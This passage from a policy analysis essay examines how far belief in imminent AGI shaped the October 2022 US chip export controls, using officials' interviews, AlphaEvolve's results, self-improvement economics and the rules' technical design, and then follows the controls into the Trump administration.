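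He also said that, while in office, he and his colleagues thought they were building a foundation for something that would not arrive before they left. They had talked to economists about AI and jobs, and knew that mass disruption was not a question for 2023 or 2024. These remarks imply that they expected it no earlier than January 2025, but give no latest date.

Klein thought the administration's actions didn't match such a belief. If the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, he asked, why was almost everything voluntary? By Buchanan's own account, the closest the administration came to regulating AI companies was to require the top few to share their safety test results. Buchanan's reply, quoted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, was that officials could consistently look at the lines on a graph and conclude that something was coming pretty soon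 without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He considered the chip restrictions unusual because they were clearly useful early on, while the rest was still unclear. His defence is reasonable, but it is more consistent with a general sense that AI was moving fast than with a confident forecast with a date.

Listeners disagreed about how seriously to take the interview. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* says Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade, which allows more time than "a couple of years". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but said Klein was too certain that it was more or less imminent.

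Sullivan was more guarded when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025. He called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" and said the government had to make strategic decisions on that basis. But he didn't think it was inevitable, or certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagreed about how many obstacles remained.

After leaving office, he read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. He sent it to many people and phoned some of them to ask how accurate they thought it was. Some technologists called it totally credible, while others found it less so. The scenario came out in April 2025, too late to have influenced the restrictions, but the mixed answers resembled the disagreement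 he had described in office.

There was no single official timeline, even between the two men working on the same policy in the same White House. One considered AGI-like systems quite likely by January 2029, while the other would say only that they were possible.

### Forecasts and planning assumptions

Sullivan called his view a planning assumption, which is a decision about what to prepare for rather than a forecast of how likely it is. It can make sense to prepare for an event that probably won't happen, just as most people who insure a house don't expect it to burn down.

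Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose restrictions on a rival cost the country that imposes them $20 billion. If AGI arrives within five years and nobody has restricted the rival, the damage comes to $1,000 billion, and restrictions would prevent 30 per cent of it. If the chance of AGI in that period is 10 per cent, then:

expected benefit = 0.10 × 0.30 × $1,000 billion = $30 billion

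That is more than $20 billion, so the restrictions are worth having, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that they turn out to have been unnecessary for this purpose. The lowest probability that justifies them is:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of damage prevented × damage) = 20 ÷ (0.30 × 1,000) ≈ 6.7 per cent

An official who uses this reasoning doesn't have to settle the argument between the technologists. It's enough to be fairly sure that the chance is above 7 per cent. But the answer changes easily when the other figures do:

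| Invented case | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI, restrictions prevent 30% of the damage | $30bn | $20bn | Gain of $10bn |
| The same, but restrictions prevent only 10% | $10bn | $20bn | Loss of $10bn |
| As in the first case, but restrictions add one percentage point to the chance of a conflict costing $2,000bn | $30bn | $40bn | Loss of $10bn |
| 1% chance of AGI, with damage of $10,000bn | $30bn | $20bn | Gain of $10bn |

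The last case is the most worrying because an official can justify nearly any policy by imagining a larger disaster. The expected harm is the same if AGI is ten times less likely but ten times more harmful, and nobody can measure either figure well.

The calculation also leaves out time and alternatives. If AGI hasn't arrived after five years, the government has to decide whether to pay again, and the rival may have built its own chip industry by then. The same $20 billion might also prevent more damage if the government spent it on securing AI laboratories and power grids. Buchanan acknowledged part of this problem when he told ChinaTalk that the best defence of the chip policy was that it buys time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use the time. The 30 per cent in the example therefore depends on what the government does while its rival is behind, not just on the restrictions.

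### AlphaEvolve and the 23 per cent

In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan said he saw no sign of AI progress slowing. His main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he considered the best evidence so far of recursive self-improvement. He said that people had multiplied matrices (grids of numbers) the same way for more than 50 years, and that AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it 23 per cent better. If true, this would be a large advance, because matrix multiplication is one of the main operations in training AI.

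His description combines two separate results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains the method behind both. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program, automatic evaluators run and score each new version, and the system bases the next round on the most promising ones. One result was a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previously known procedure, based on the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. This is the advance on 50 years of mathematics that he described, and it reduces the number of multiplications by about 2 per cent.

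The 23 per cent figure is from an engineering result. A chip can't multiply two very large matrices at once, so software divides the job into smaller pieces, and the speed depends on how it divides them. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide the work in one routine, or kernel, used in training Gemini. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with rules designed by human experts, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*.

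Running the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, gave both figures in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. The speedup reduced the kernel's own running time by 19 per cent, so a 1 per cent saving overall implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of training time.

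Ordinary progress in AI is much faster than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. At that rate, researchers cut it by 1 per cent in about three days (log(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ log 3 × 365 ≈ 3.3).

AlphaEvolve still produced a feedback loop, since Gemini helped to make Gemini cheaper to train. It also recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling, and cut kernel tuning from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But it works only where a computer can score the answer, which is hard for a question such as what to research next. Buchanan was right that an AI system had contributed to its successor's development, but a single saving of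 1 per cent can't show whether such contributions get larger from one generation to the next.

### Where self-improvement stands in late 2026

Better evidence now comes from measures of how much AI speeds up whole teams of researchers and engineers, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collected. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic found that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

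None of these measures the speed of AI progress. The first two rely on people's own estimates, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily done eight times as much useful work. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress, which is possible even if its engineers are four times as productive. If half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up fourfold, and the other half on waiting for experiments that run no faster, the whole process takes 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Experiments take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 per cent.

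Cunningham and colleagues then ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers, more training compute or any other growing input from outside. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation isn't enough to produce it if improvements get harder to find too quickly. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

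The three factors form a loop in which more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product of the three factors is above 1, each cycle adds more than the one before.

To estimate it, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is about 9 per cent. Over 16 points, a 9 per cent gain per point would multiply productivity by about four (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and a 15 per cent gain would multiply it by more than nine.

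Whether the gains die out depends on whether the figure is 9 or 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues take the third factor to be about 6.5, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. If the return to research is about 1, which is close to what their 15 per cent threshold implies, the product is currently 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59. If a laboratory then hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10 per cent, the resulting improvement in AI adds about another 5.9 per cent, the improvement from that adds 3.4 per cent, and so on, until the total reaches about 24 per cent (10 ÷ (1 − 0.585)). AI more than doubles the effect of the new staff, but the gains still die out. At 15 per cent per point, the product would be about 1 and the additions wouldn't shrink.

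These numbers are very uncertain. The 9 per cent comes from the productivity reports described above, and AI companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend running AI for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues also find the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They describe two ways an acceleration could fall short of what officials feared. First, it might be temporary, because some improvements have a limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI working on it is. Second, AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at law, diplomacy or running a factory. AI research would then speed up a great deal before anyone had AGI.

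A government also can't rely on noticing when the loop begins to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which is above 1 when improvements amplify from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. So the trend lines that impressed Buchanan were evidence of fast progress, but they couldn't show whether AI was causing it. To find out, officials would need figures that companies mostly keep private, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

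Forecasts of AGI still range from a few years to several decades, partly because forecasters disagree about what counts as AGI. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. They gave the full automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2116, though a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do their jobs. An official who picks a date from a survey like this is also choosing a definition, perhaps without noticing.

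### How the early expectations have turned out

The expectation behind the chip restrictions, that AI would keep improving with more compute, has held up well. Cunningham and colleagues report that the relationship between training compute and capability has closely followed a steady curve over many orders of magnitude. Buchanan's expectation about cyber operations has also come true, at least in part. He gave ChinaTalk two examples. Big Sleep, a Google system, has found serious, previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic has reported an operation, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key steps on its own.

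One assumption in Sullivan's 2022 exercise failed for political reasons. He told The Verge that the scenarios were based on the United States keeping its export controls, and that he hadn't considered that a later administration might roll them back. He said this may have been a failure of imagination.

It is too early to judge the predictions about AGI. The people who told Klein in early 2025 that it was two to three years away were predicting that it would arrive between early 2027 and early 2028. No single outcome can prove Sullivan's "distinct possibility" wrong, because an event with a 10 or 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. Buchanan's forecast runs until Trump leaves office in January 2029, but people may still disagree then about whether he was right, because he predicted something like AGI that doesn't quite meet the full definition.

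## How much of the October 2022 policy rested on this belief?

The people who designed the October 2022 controls had worked out most of the argument for the policy before joining the government. Their published case was about chips, China's reliance on imports and AI's growing importance to national security. It is harder to establish whether some of them also had AGI in mind, and whether that changed what they did.

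### From a research centre to the White House

Much of the early work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. That foundation, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also funded work on global health and farm animal welfare, and it considered advanced AI a possible cause of global catastrophe. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

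Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all worked at CSET in 2020. They co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Buchanan also wrote a paper on what he called the AI triad of algorithms, data and computing power.

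*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a 2020 paper by Khan and Carrick Flynn, proposed that the United States and its allies refuse to sell China the machines that make such chips. China would then have to keep importing the chips, and the supplying countries could turn away particular buyers, such as a weapons laboratory. The October 2022 controls adopted the restriction on machines, but they also cut off the best AI chips for every buyer in China, which gave up much of the dependence that Khan and Flynn wanted to preserve.

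Ideas also came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. Chris McGuire, on loan from the State Department, was its research director. McGuire told The Wire China that he and his colleagues had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. In its March 2021 final report, the commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment and a national goal of staying two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

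Most of this group joined the Biden administration in 2021. Matheny took a senior technology post shared between the National Security Council and the White House science office. Chhabra ran the council's new technology directorate, where McGuire also worked. Khan and Buchanan also joined the White House. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Matheny left to lead the RAND Corporation, a research institute, a few months before the rules came out.

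Buchanan told ChinaTalk that when he made a point in one meeting, somebody replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but their work in government was practice. He said the theory had been the easy part, since he and others had published it in 2019 and 2020.

### The dispute inside the administration

Work on the rules began before Biden's inauguration, starting with chipmaking equipment. The limits on AI chips were an extension of that plan, according to The Wire China. An equipment ban takes full effect only over the years a country needs to build factories and improve their output, so it suits a contest that lasts decades. The order in which the rules were developed is therefore relevant to motive, because an official who expected AGI by 2027 would probably have started with the chips.

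The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, reconstructed the next two years from interviews with former officials. By the summer of 2021 the technology directorate had settled its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council approved. The directorate had assessed the risks with the Pentagon and the science office, and through informal contacts at the leading AI companies. The Pentagon was concerned that China's armed forces were catching up. The directorate was also thinking about AI, and its staff assumed that capability would rise exponentially with computing power over time, so small restrictions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later.

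That reasoning works if the restrictions slow the growth of China's computing power year after year. Suppose its stock of AI compute would have quadrupled every year, and that restrictions reduce the growth to 2.5 times a year. The stock after five years is then smaller by a factor of:

(4 ÷ 2.5)^5 = 1.6^5 ≈ 10.5

If the government waits three years to act, the restrictions have only two years to work, and the factor is 1.6², or about 2.6. By contrast, a one-time cut that halved China's stock without changing its growth rate would leave the stock at half its expected size in the fifth year, no matter when the cut happened.

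But on the 2020 scaling curve, a tenfold gap in compute raises a model's prediction error by only about 12 per cent (10.5^0.05 ≈ 1.12). The directorate's staff therefore had to believe that modest differences in error would turn into large differences in ability, as they seemed to with GPT-3.

The Treasury led the opposition, with support from the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up regardless. They thought the United States would have more leverage in later negotiations over AI if Chinese AI ran on American chips. They also believed a cutoff would push Beijing to build its own chip industry. They trusted Beijing no more than their colleagues did, given its record of stealing intellectual property.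 Their view on the value of dependence was close to what Khan and Flynn had recommended in 2020.

Supporters of the controls replied that President Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so the dependence would not last. They argued that in the meantime, sales would help China's military and hackers develop AI models faster. The commission and CSET had also concluded that China would find it very hard to make advanced chips alone, because it lacked the expertise to build the machines needed.

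President Biden sided with the National Security Council. Carnegie's researchers describe his reason as the common-sense view that the United States should not give China technology that could endanger American lives. He also told his staff to be "surgical" and keep the restrictions narrow. But four people told The Wire China that his instruction on economic and technological competition with China in general was to "go for the jugular".

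A new Nvidia chip and a crisis over Taiwan explain much of the timing of the October 2022 rules. A first plan was ready by late 2021, and Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands then moved slowly. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, the successor to the A100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One official told Carnegie that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official told The Wire China that the rules were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises had clarified the need to act quickly.

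### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan announced a new aim for export controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules. He spoke at a conference run by a group that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* calls this policy the "Sullivan Doctrine".

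This went further than the two-generation lead the commission had proposed a year and a half earlier. Carnegie's researchers write that officials abandoned that goal because they thought a buyer would soon be able to combine enough older chips to match the computing power of the newest ones for training AI. Nvidia's published figures for three generations of chips illustrate this.

| Chip | Launch | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Number needed to match 10,000 H100s | Power the chips draw |
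|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | about 79,000 | 24 megawatts |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | about 32,000 | 13 megawatts |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |

A two-generation lead in chips does much less to hold back the training of large AI models than it does to hold back weapons that carry their own chips. A missile may not have room for eight old chips in place of one new one, but a data centre can hold 79,000 old chips. A buyer two generations behind would spend more on chips, use over three times as much electricity, and lose some performance because more chips have to exchange more data. A determined government could accept these drawbacks.

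So the new aim followed from a belief about AI, that total computing power decides which models a country can train. The aim doesn't depend on whether the best of those models will be AGI. "As large as possible" goes further, because it means no lead is ever big enough. Someone who expected self-improving AI would have a reason to want that, and so would someone who saw no benefit in selling a rival anything useful.

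Sullivan gave other reasons in the speech. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade. He listed AI as one kind of computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems, and did not mention AGI. His main evidence that export controls could work was the Western restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that such controls could harm adversaries and weaken their forces over time.

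The Russian example grew out of the plans for China. According to two people who spoke to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, as it was preparing to do against China. It applied the rule to Russia the following February. By the time he gave the speech, Sullivan had seen the rule used in a war, which gave him a motive for the China rules that was unrelated to language models.

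### Evidence that officials had AGI in mind

The most direct evidence that belief in near AGI mattered is an August 2025 WIRED account based on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts. According to WIRED, some key officials thought AI was approaching one or more inflection points, and some thought self-improving AI or AGI might not be far off. The word "some" leaves open how many thought so and how senior they were.

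Carnegie's researchers make a stronger claim. They write that Biden officials told them technology restrictions would be an essential tool for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". They also write that Biden's China strategy reflected a wider belief that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were close to revolutions that would bring disproportionate gains to whichever countries got there first. This is strong evidence if officials themselves used the term AGI in 2021 and 2022, but the phrase is the researchers' summary of interviews held years later, when "the race to AGI" had become a common way to talk about competition in AI.

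Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2025, three days before Sullivan left office, that whatever Biden's senior officials said in public, in private they always came back to China. Every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI, and "nothing else matters, they basically said". The reporters gave this as the reason for the chip restrictions.

The column is good evidence that officials cared more about AI than the published rules suggest. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because an official could want to beat China in AI to get better drones or a larger software industry. The reporters did not say which officials they had spoken to, or whether those officials had worked on the 2022 rules. The column mostly describes the administration's thinking in January 2025, after it had spent two years dealing with the consequences of ChatGPT.

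Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review that the controls grew from two earlier sources. One was "compute governance", the proposal to manage AI's dangers by restricting hardware. He says it began among AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and names a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI as an influence. The other was Washington's growing interest in chokepoints, which are products that a rival needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2021 and 2022, he says, a general concern about misuse became a concern about China and what it might do if it reached AGI first. He adds that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to CSET and that former CSET staff heavily influenced Sullivan.

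Other critics say that longtermists shaped the rules. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and many regard advanced AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy supported much of their work. Matheny's 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, shows his connection to these ideas.

The connections that Triolo and these critics describe are real, but they don't show what the officials were trying to achieve. A grant to a research centre is poor evidence of what each person there believed. The interest in chokepoints also had another origin. The first Trump administration used them against China before any of the CSET group entered the White House, and no one has suggested that it did so out of fear of AGI. It cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories, put China's leading chipmaker on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling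 China the most advanced chipmaking machines.

The rules also fit longtermism only partly. Someone who mainly fears that AI might escape human control has as much reason to worry about a laboratory in San Francisco as about one in Beijing, but the October 2022 controls placed no limits on American AI companies and may even have helped them by holding back competitors. Some longtermists support the controls because they want the more cautious country to stay ahead, while others fear that a race will make both sides careless, so longtermism alone does not lead to this policy. More plausibly, people worried about AI risk helped spread the idea that compute matters, and officials with other goals then used it.

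### Evidence for simpler motives

Buchanan has denied that the policy depended on AGI. He told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said that officials justified the rules by talking about nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the same chips, and that everything they said was true.

His argument is about whether the policy was sound, but a person can have several good reasons for doing something and still act mainly on one of them. Buchanan said in the same interview that his own position was always "maximalist", and his convictions came from scaling laws and GPT-3, which have little to do with modelling nuclear explosions. Chhabra's remark that the controls would not really affect weapons modelling also suggests that it was not the main motive. If the argument is right, the published reason was true, but it was not the one that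 mattered most to Buchanan.

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that not arming a competitor was the "original impetus" for the controls, and that the government wanted to leave products such as gaming chips unrestricted. In his telling, generative AI and large language models later widened officials' view of what the restrictions should cover. This differs in emphasis from Chhabra's recollection that people in the government were already paying close attention to language models in 2022. Both accounts may be right, because Chhabra's staff followed AI full time, while Sullivan was also dealing with the war in Ukraine.

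Alan Estevez, who issued the rules as head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, thought it better for an adversary to lag behind, whether or not an inflection point in AI was coming. He described his bureau's job as putting obstacles in China's way while subsidies for American chip factories helped the United States run faster. Unless the controls had serious drawbacks, an official with this view would support them under almost any estimate of when AGI will arrive.

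His superior, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, expected less from the restrictions. She called them "speed bumps", and in December 2024, as The Wire China reports, she said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". Someone who expected AGI within a few years would value a short delay, because it might decide who got there first. Raimondo used the phrase "speed bumps" to play the restrictions down, which suggests that she did not see the contest that way. In the 2023 revision, her department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and three other departments overruled it.

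Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, rejects both the military explanation and the one based on AGI. He called the idea that the controls are about China's military "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the real aim is economic competition, because China's army will get whatever AI it needs and the chip restrictions mainly affect ordinary businesses and consumers. Ball wasn't in government in 2022, so he is judging the policy by its effects. Those effects are poor evidence of intent, because a government that wanted to restrict only the military could have produced them too if it couldn't tell military buyers from civilian ones.

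### What the design of the rules suggests

Officials choose their words for an audience, so the policy's numerical thresholds and exemptions are useful additional evidence of their motives, since some fit one motive better than another. Earlier US limits on computer sales are a useful comparison because they had the same nuclear purpose that Buchanan mentioned.

In 1996 the Clinton administration set two limits on computer sales to China and several dozen other countries. American companies needed an individual licence to sell a military buyer a computer that exceeded 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, or a civilian buyer one that exceeded 7,000 million. The government kept raising the limits as ordinary computers improved, and by 2002 the figure was 190,000 million. The October 2022 controls instead treated civilian and military buyers alike and set a performance limit that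 did not rise as chips improved.

The older motives explain fairly well why the cutoff included civilian buyers, since officials were concerned about military-civil fusion. A fear of AGI would lead to the same rule, because private companies would probably be the ones to build AGI. The general cutoff therefore doesn't show whether the older motives or the fear of AGI led to it.

The fixed limit is harder to explain by weapons modelling alone. The government also worried about nuclear simulations in the 1990s, and it raised its limits anyway, although one could argue that a simulation needs the same amount of computing in any year and so the limit should stay where it is. With a fixed limit, the gap between what China may buy and what Americans may buy grows with each new chip, which is what "as large of a lead as possible" means in practice. The A100 was 4 per cent above the 4,800 limit.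 By the bureau's formula, the H100 scores about 15,800, or 3.3 times the limit, and Nvidia's later B200 scores about 36,000, or 7.5 times. Officials planned to review the rules every year, but when they revised the chip limits in 2023 they made them stricter and left the figure of 4,800 in place.

The way officials measured chips also shows that they wanted to catch AI hardware. They multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation, but AI training works well with 16 bits or fewer. At 64 bits the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, so its score is 19.5 × 64 = 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. It exceeded the limit only because of its speed at the short numbers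 that AI uses. The bureau wrote a separate test for supercomputers, which counts operations at 64 and 32 bits and fits the published concern with weapons design.

Other parts of the rules had little to do with AGI. They restricted equipment for factories that make advanced flash memory, which is a minor part of what an AI developer needs. A wish to hold back China's chip industry in general, or to deny its armed forces a domestic supply of chips, explains these restrictions much better.

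The gaps in the October 2022 rules count against the idea that fear of imminent AGI drove them. The rules let Nvidia sell the A800 to China for a year, did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and did not cover high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Buchanan now says he would have restricted such memory earlier and used the 2023 measure of performance density from the start. Some of the gaps were mistakes. Sullivan told ChinaTalk (*Jake Sullivan*) that the test for data speed had not made sense and that officials were learning as they went.

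Other limits were deliberate. Sullivan cited the risk of Chinese retaliation, the aim of restricting only technology with real national security uses, and the need to win support from allies, companies and a divided government. If the government had been convinced that China might reach AGI within five years, and that the consequences would be permanent, it would surely have accepted more friction with the Netherlands to prevent it.

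| Feature of the October 2022 controls | Weapons and surveillance | Belief that compute drives AI progress | Belief that AGI was near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for civilian buyers | Explains it, given military-civil fusion | Explains it | Explains it |
| Chip limit that does not rise | Explains it only in part | Explains it | Explains it |
| Chip score that counts short numbers | Explains it poorly | Explains it | Explains it |
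| Limits on flash memory factories | Explains it in part | Explains it poorly | Explains it poorly |
| Slower links, foreign data centres and fast memory left open | Compatible | Awkward | Hard to reconcile |

The two right-hand columns are nearly the same. The belief in compute is enough to explain the features that the older motives don't, and adding a belief in near AGI explains nothing more. The two beliefs differ much only on the gaps, which fit the more modest belief in compute better.

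### How much the belief mattered

The interviews deserve some suspicion. Nearly all of them took place after ChatGPT's release, so hindsight may have shaped the answers. Many officials spoke anonymously, so readers can't check what they worked on or what they wrote at the time. Chhabra and Buchanan also have ties to Anthropic, which says very powerful AI is close.

These interests favour different claims. A former official who wants to look far-sighted has a reason to say he saw AGI coming. If he wants the policy to survive, he has a reason to say it makes sense without AGI, because that defence still works if AGI never arrives. Buchanan predicted AGI-like systems by January 2029, but says the controls did not depend on them. These statements are consistent, though either could also serve his interests.

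One way around the problem is to use only what officials and their future colleagues published before ChatGPT, which includes Buchanan's essay, the work at CSET, the commission's report, Sullivan's speech and the rules themselves. These leave little doubt that officials cared about computing power and American leadership in AI, but their published arguments for restricting chips don't rest on AGI or self-improving AI. This is only weak evidence that no one was thinking about them. An official who told the Treasury in 2022 that AGI was near would have risked losing the argument, and had other reasons that were easier to defend.

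Officials' motives also differed. A small group in the technology directorate was convinced that compute would decide the future of AI, and some officials took seriously the possibility that AGI was near. Sullivan listened to the group and treated very powerful AI as a possibility to prepare for. The Pentagon was worried about China's army, Estevez wanted the adversary to lag behind, and Biden saw no sense in supplying a threat. The directorate needed all of them to agree, and most could do so without any view on AGI.

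The belief that AGI was near therefore seems to have had more effect on how hard some officials pushed than on what the government finally approved. Without it, the government would almost certainly still have restricted chipmaking equipment, since the commission had recommended this and the Trump administration had already begun doing it. It would probably have cut off AI chips too, as long as officials still believed that compute drives AI progress. Without that belief about compute, they might well have kept to something like Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan, in which China would still buy most of its chips from abroad and the supplying countries would turn away selected customers.

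The internal strategy paper of summer 2021, which the White House never published, could change this assessment. It was written more than a year before ChatGPT for colleagues with security clearances, so there was less need to choose reasons that the public would accept. But Sullivan's later remarks suggest that even a secret paper might not contain a clear forecast. He told ChinaTalk that people who design AI strategy seldom work out how confident they are that AGI is coming soon, rather than slower and more uneven progress, and that their policies therefore contain many hidden assumptions.

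## What happened to the restrictions under officials who doubted that AGI was near?

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and by that summer two of his main AI advisers were saying publicly that AGI was not close. His officials still kept chip restrictions in place, though they should have dropped them if the restrictions had depended on a belief in near AGI. They allowed approved Chinese companies to buy a chip with more than three times the processing performance at which the 2023 rules begin to require a licence. But they also tightened the rules in April 2025 and November 2026, and they never offered China the newest chips. The change of government is only a partial test of how belief affects policy, because a trade war and heavy lobbying by Nvidia also influenced these decisions.

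### What Trump's advisers believed

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He meant the prediction that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become superintelligent. He pointed out that the best models had similar test scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were becoming more specialised. He added that the race was moving fast and this could change.

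In a post that same month, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proven wrong.

Sacks's evidence did show that no company had pulled away from the others by August 2025. It is weaker evidence about countries, since he was mostly comparing American companies that could all buy the same chips. A close race between them is a poor guide to what would happen to a rival with a tenth as many chips. Not everyone in the administration dismissed short timelines. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario that Sullivan had been sending to people.

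Sacks and Krishnan wanted as much of the world as possible to run its AI on American chips and models, and Sacks applied this to China too. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips cannot easily switch to another maker's, so each sale makes another more likely. Sales also fund research. Sacks argued in July 2025 that the United States should not hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to grow and then compete abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that month that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, while the United States kept its better chips for itself.

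Janet Yellen's Treasury had made much the same argument in 2021 and 2022, and President Biden had rejected it. An official can accept this argument without any opinion about AGI, though it is easier to accept if superintelligence seems distant. Accepting it also didn't commit the administration to selling China everything. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American AI to allies, but treated denying advanced computing to adversaries as a matter of national security.

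### From the H20 to the H200

The first big decision, in April 2025, went against the advisers' later argument. The government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. Its processing performance is 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the 2,400 at which the middle tier begins, and its density is only about 2.9. However, its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. Nvidia warned investors that the licence requirement would cost it up to $5.5 billion.

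On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier partners. That reasoning fits the aim of selling American technology widely, and the decision didn't reopen direct sales to China. But officials had no replacement ready, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts about eighteen months until there was one. During that time, Chinese companies could apparently rent time legally on chips in other countries, even though they were forbidden to buy those chips.

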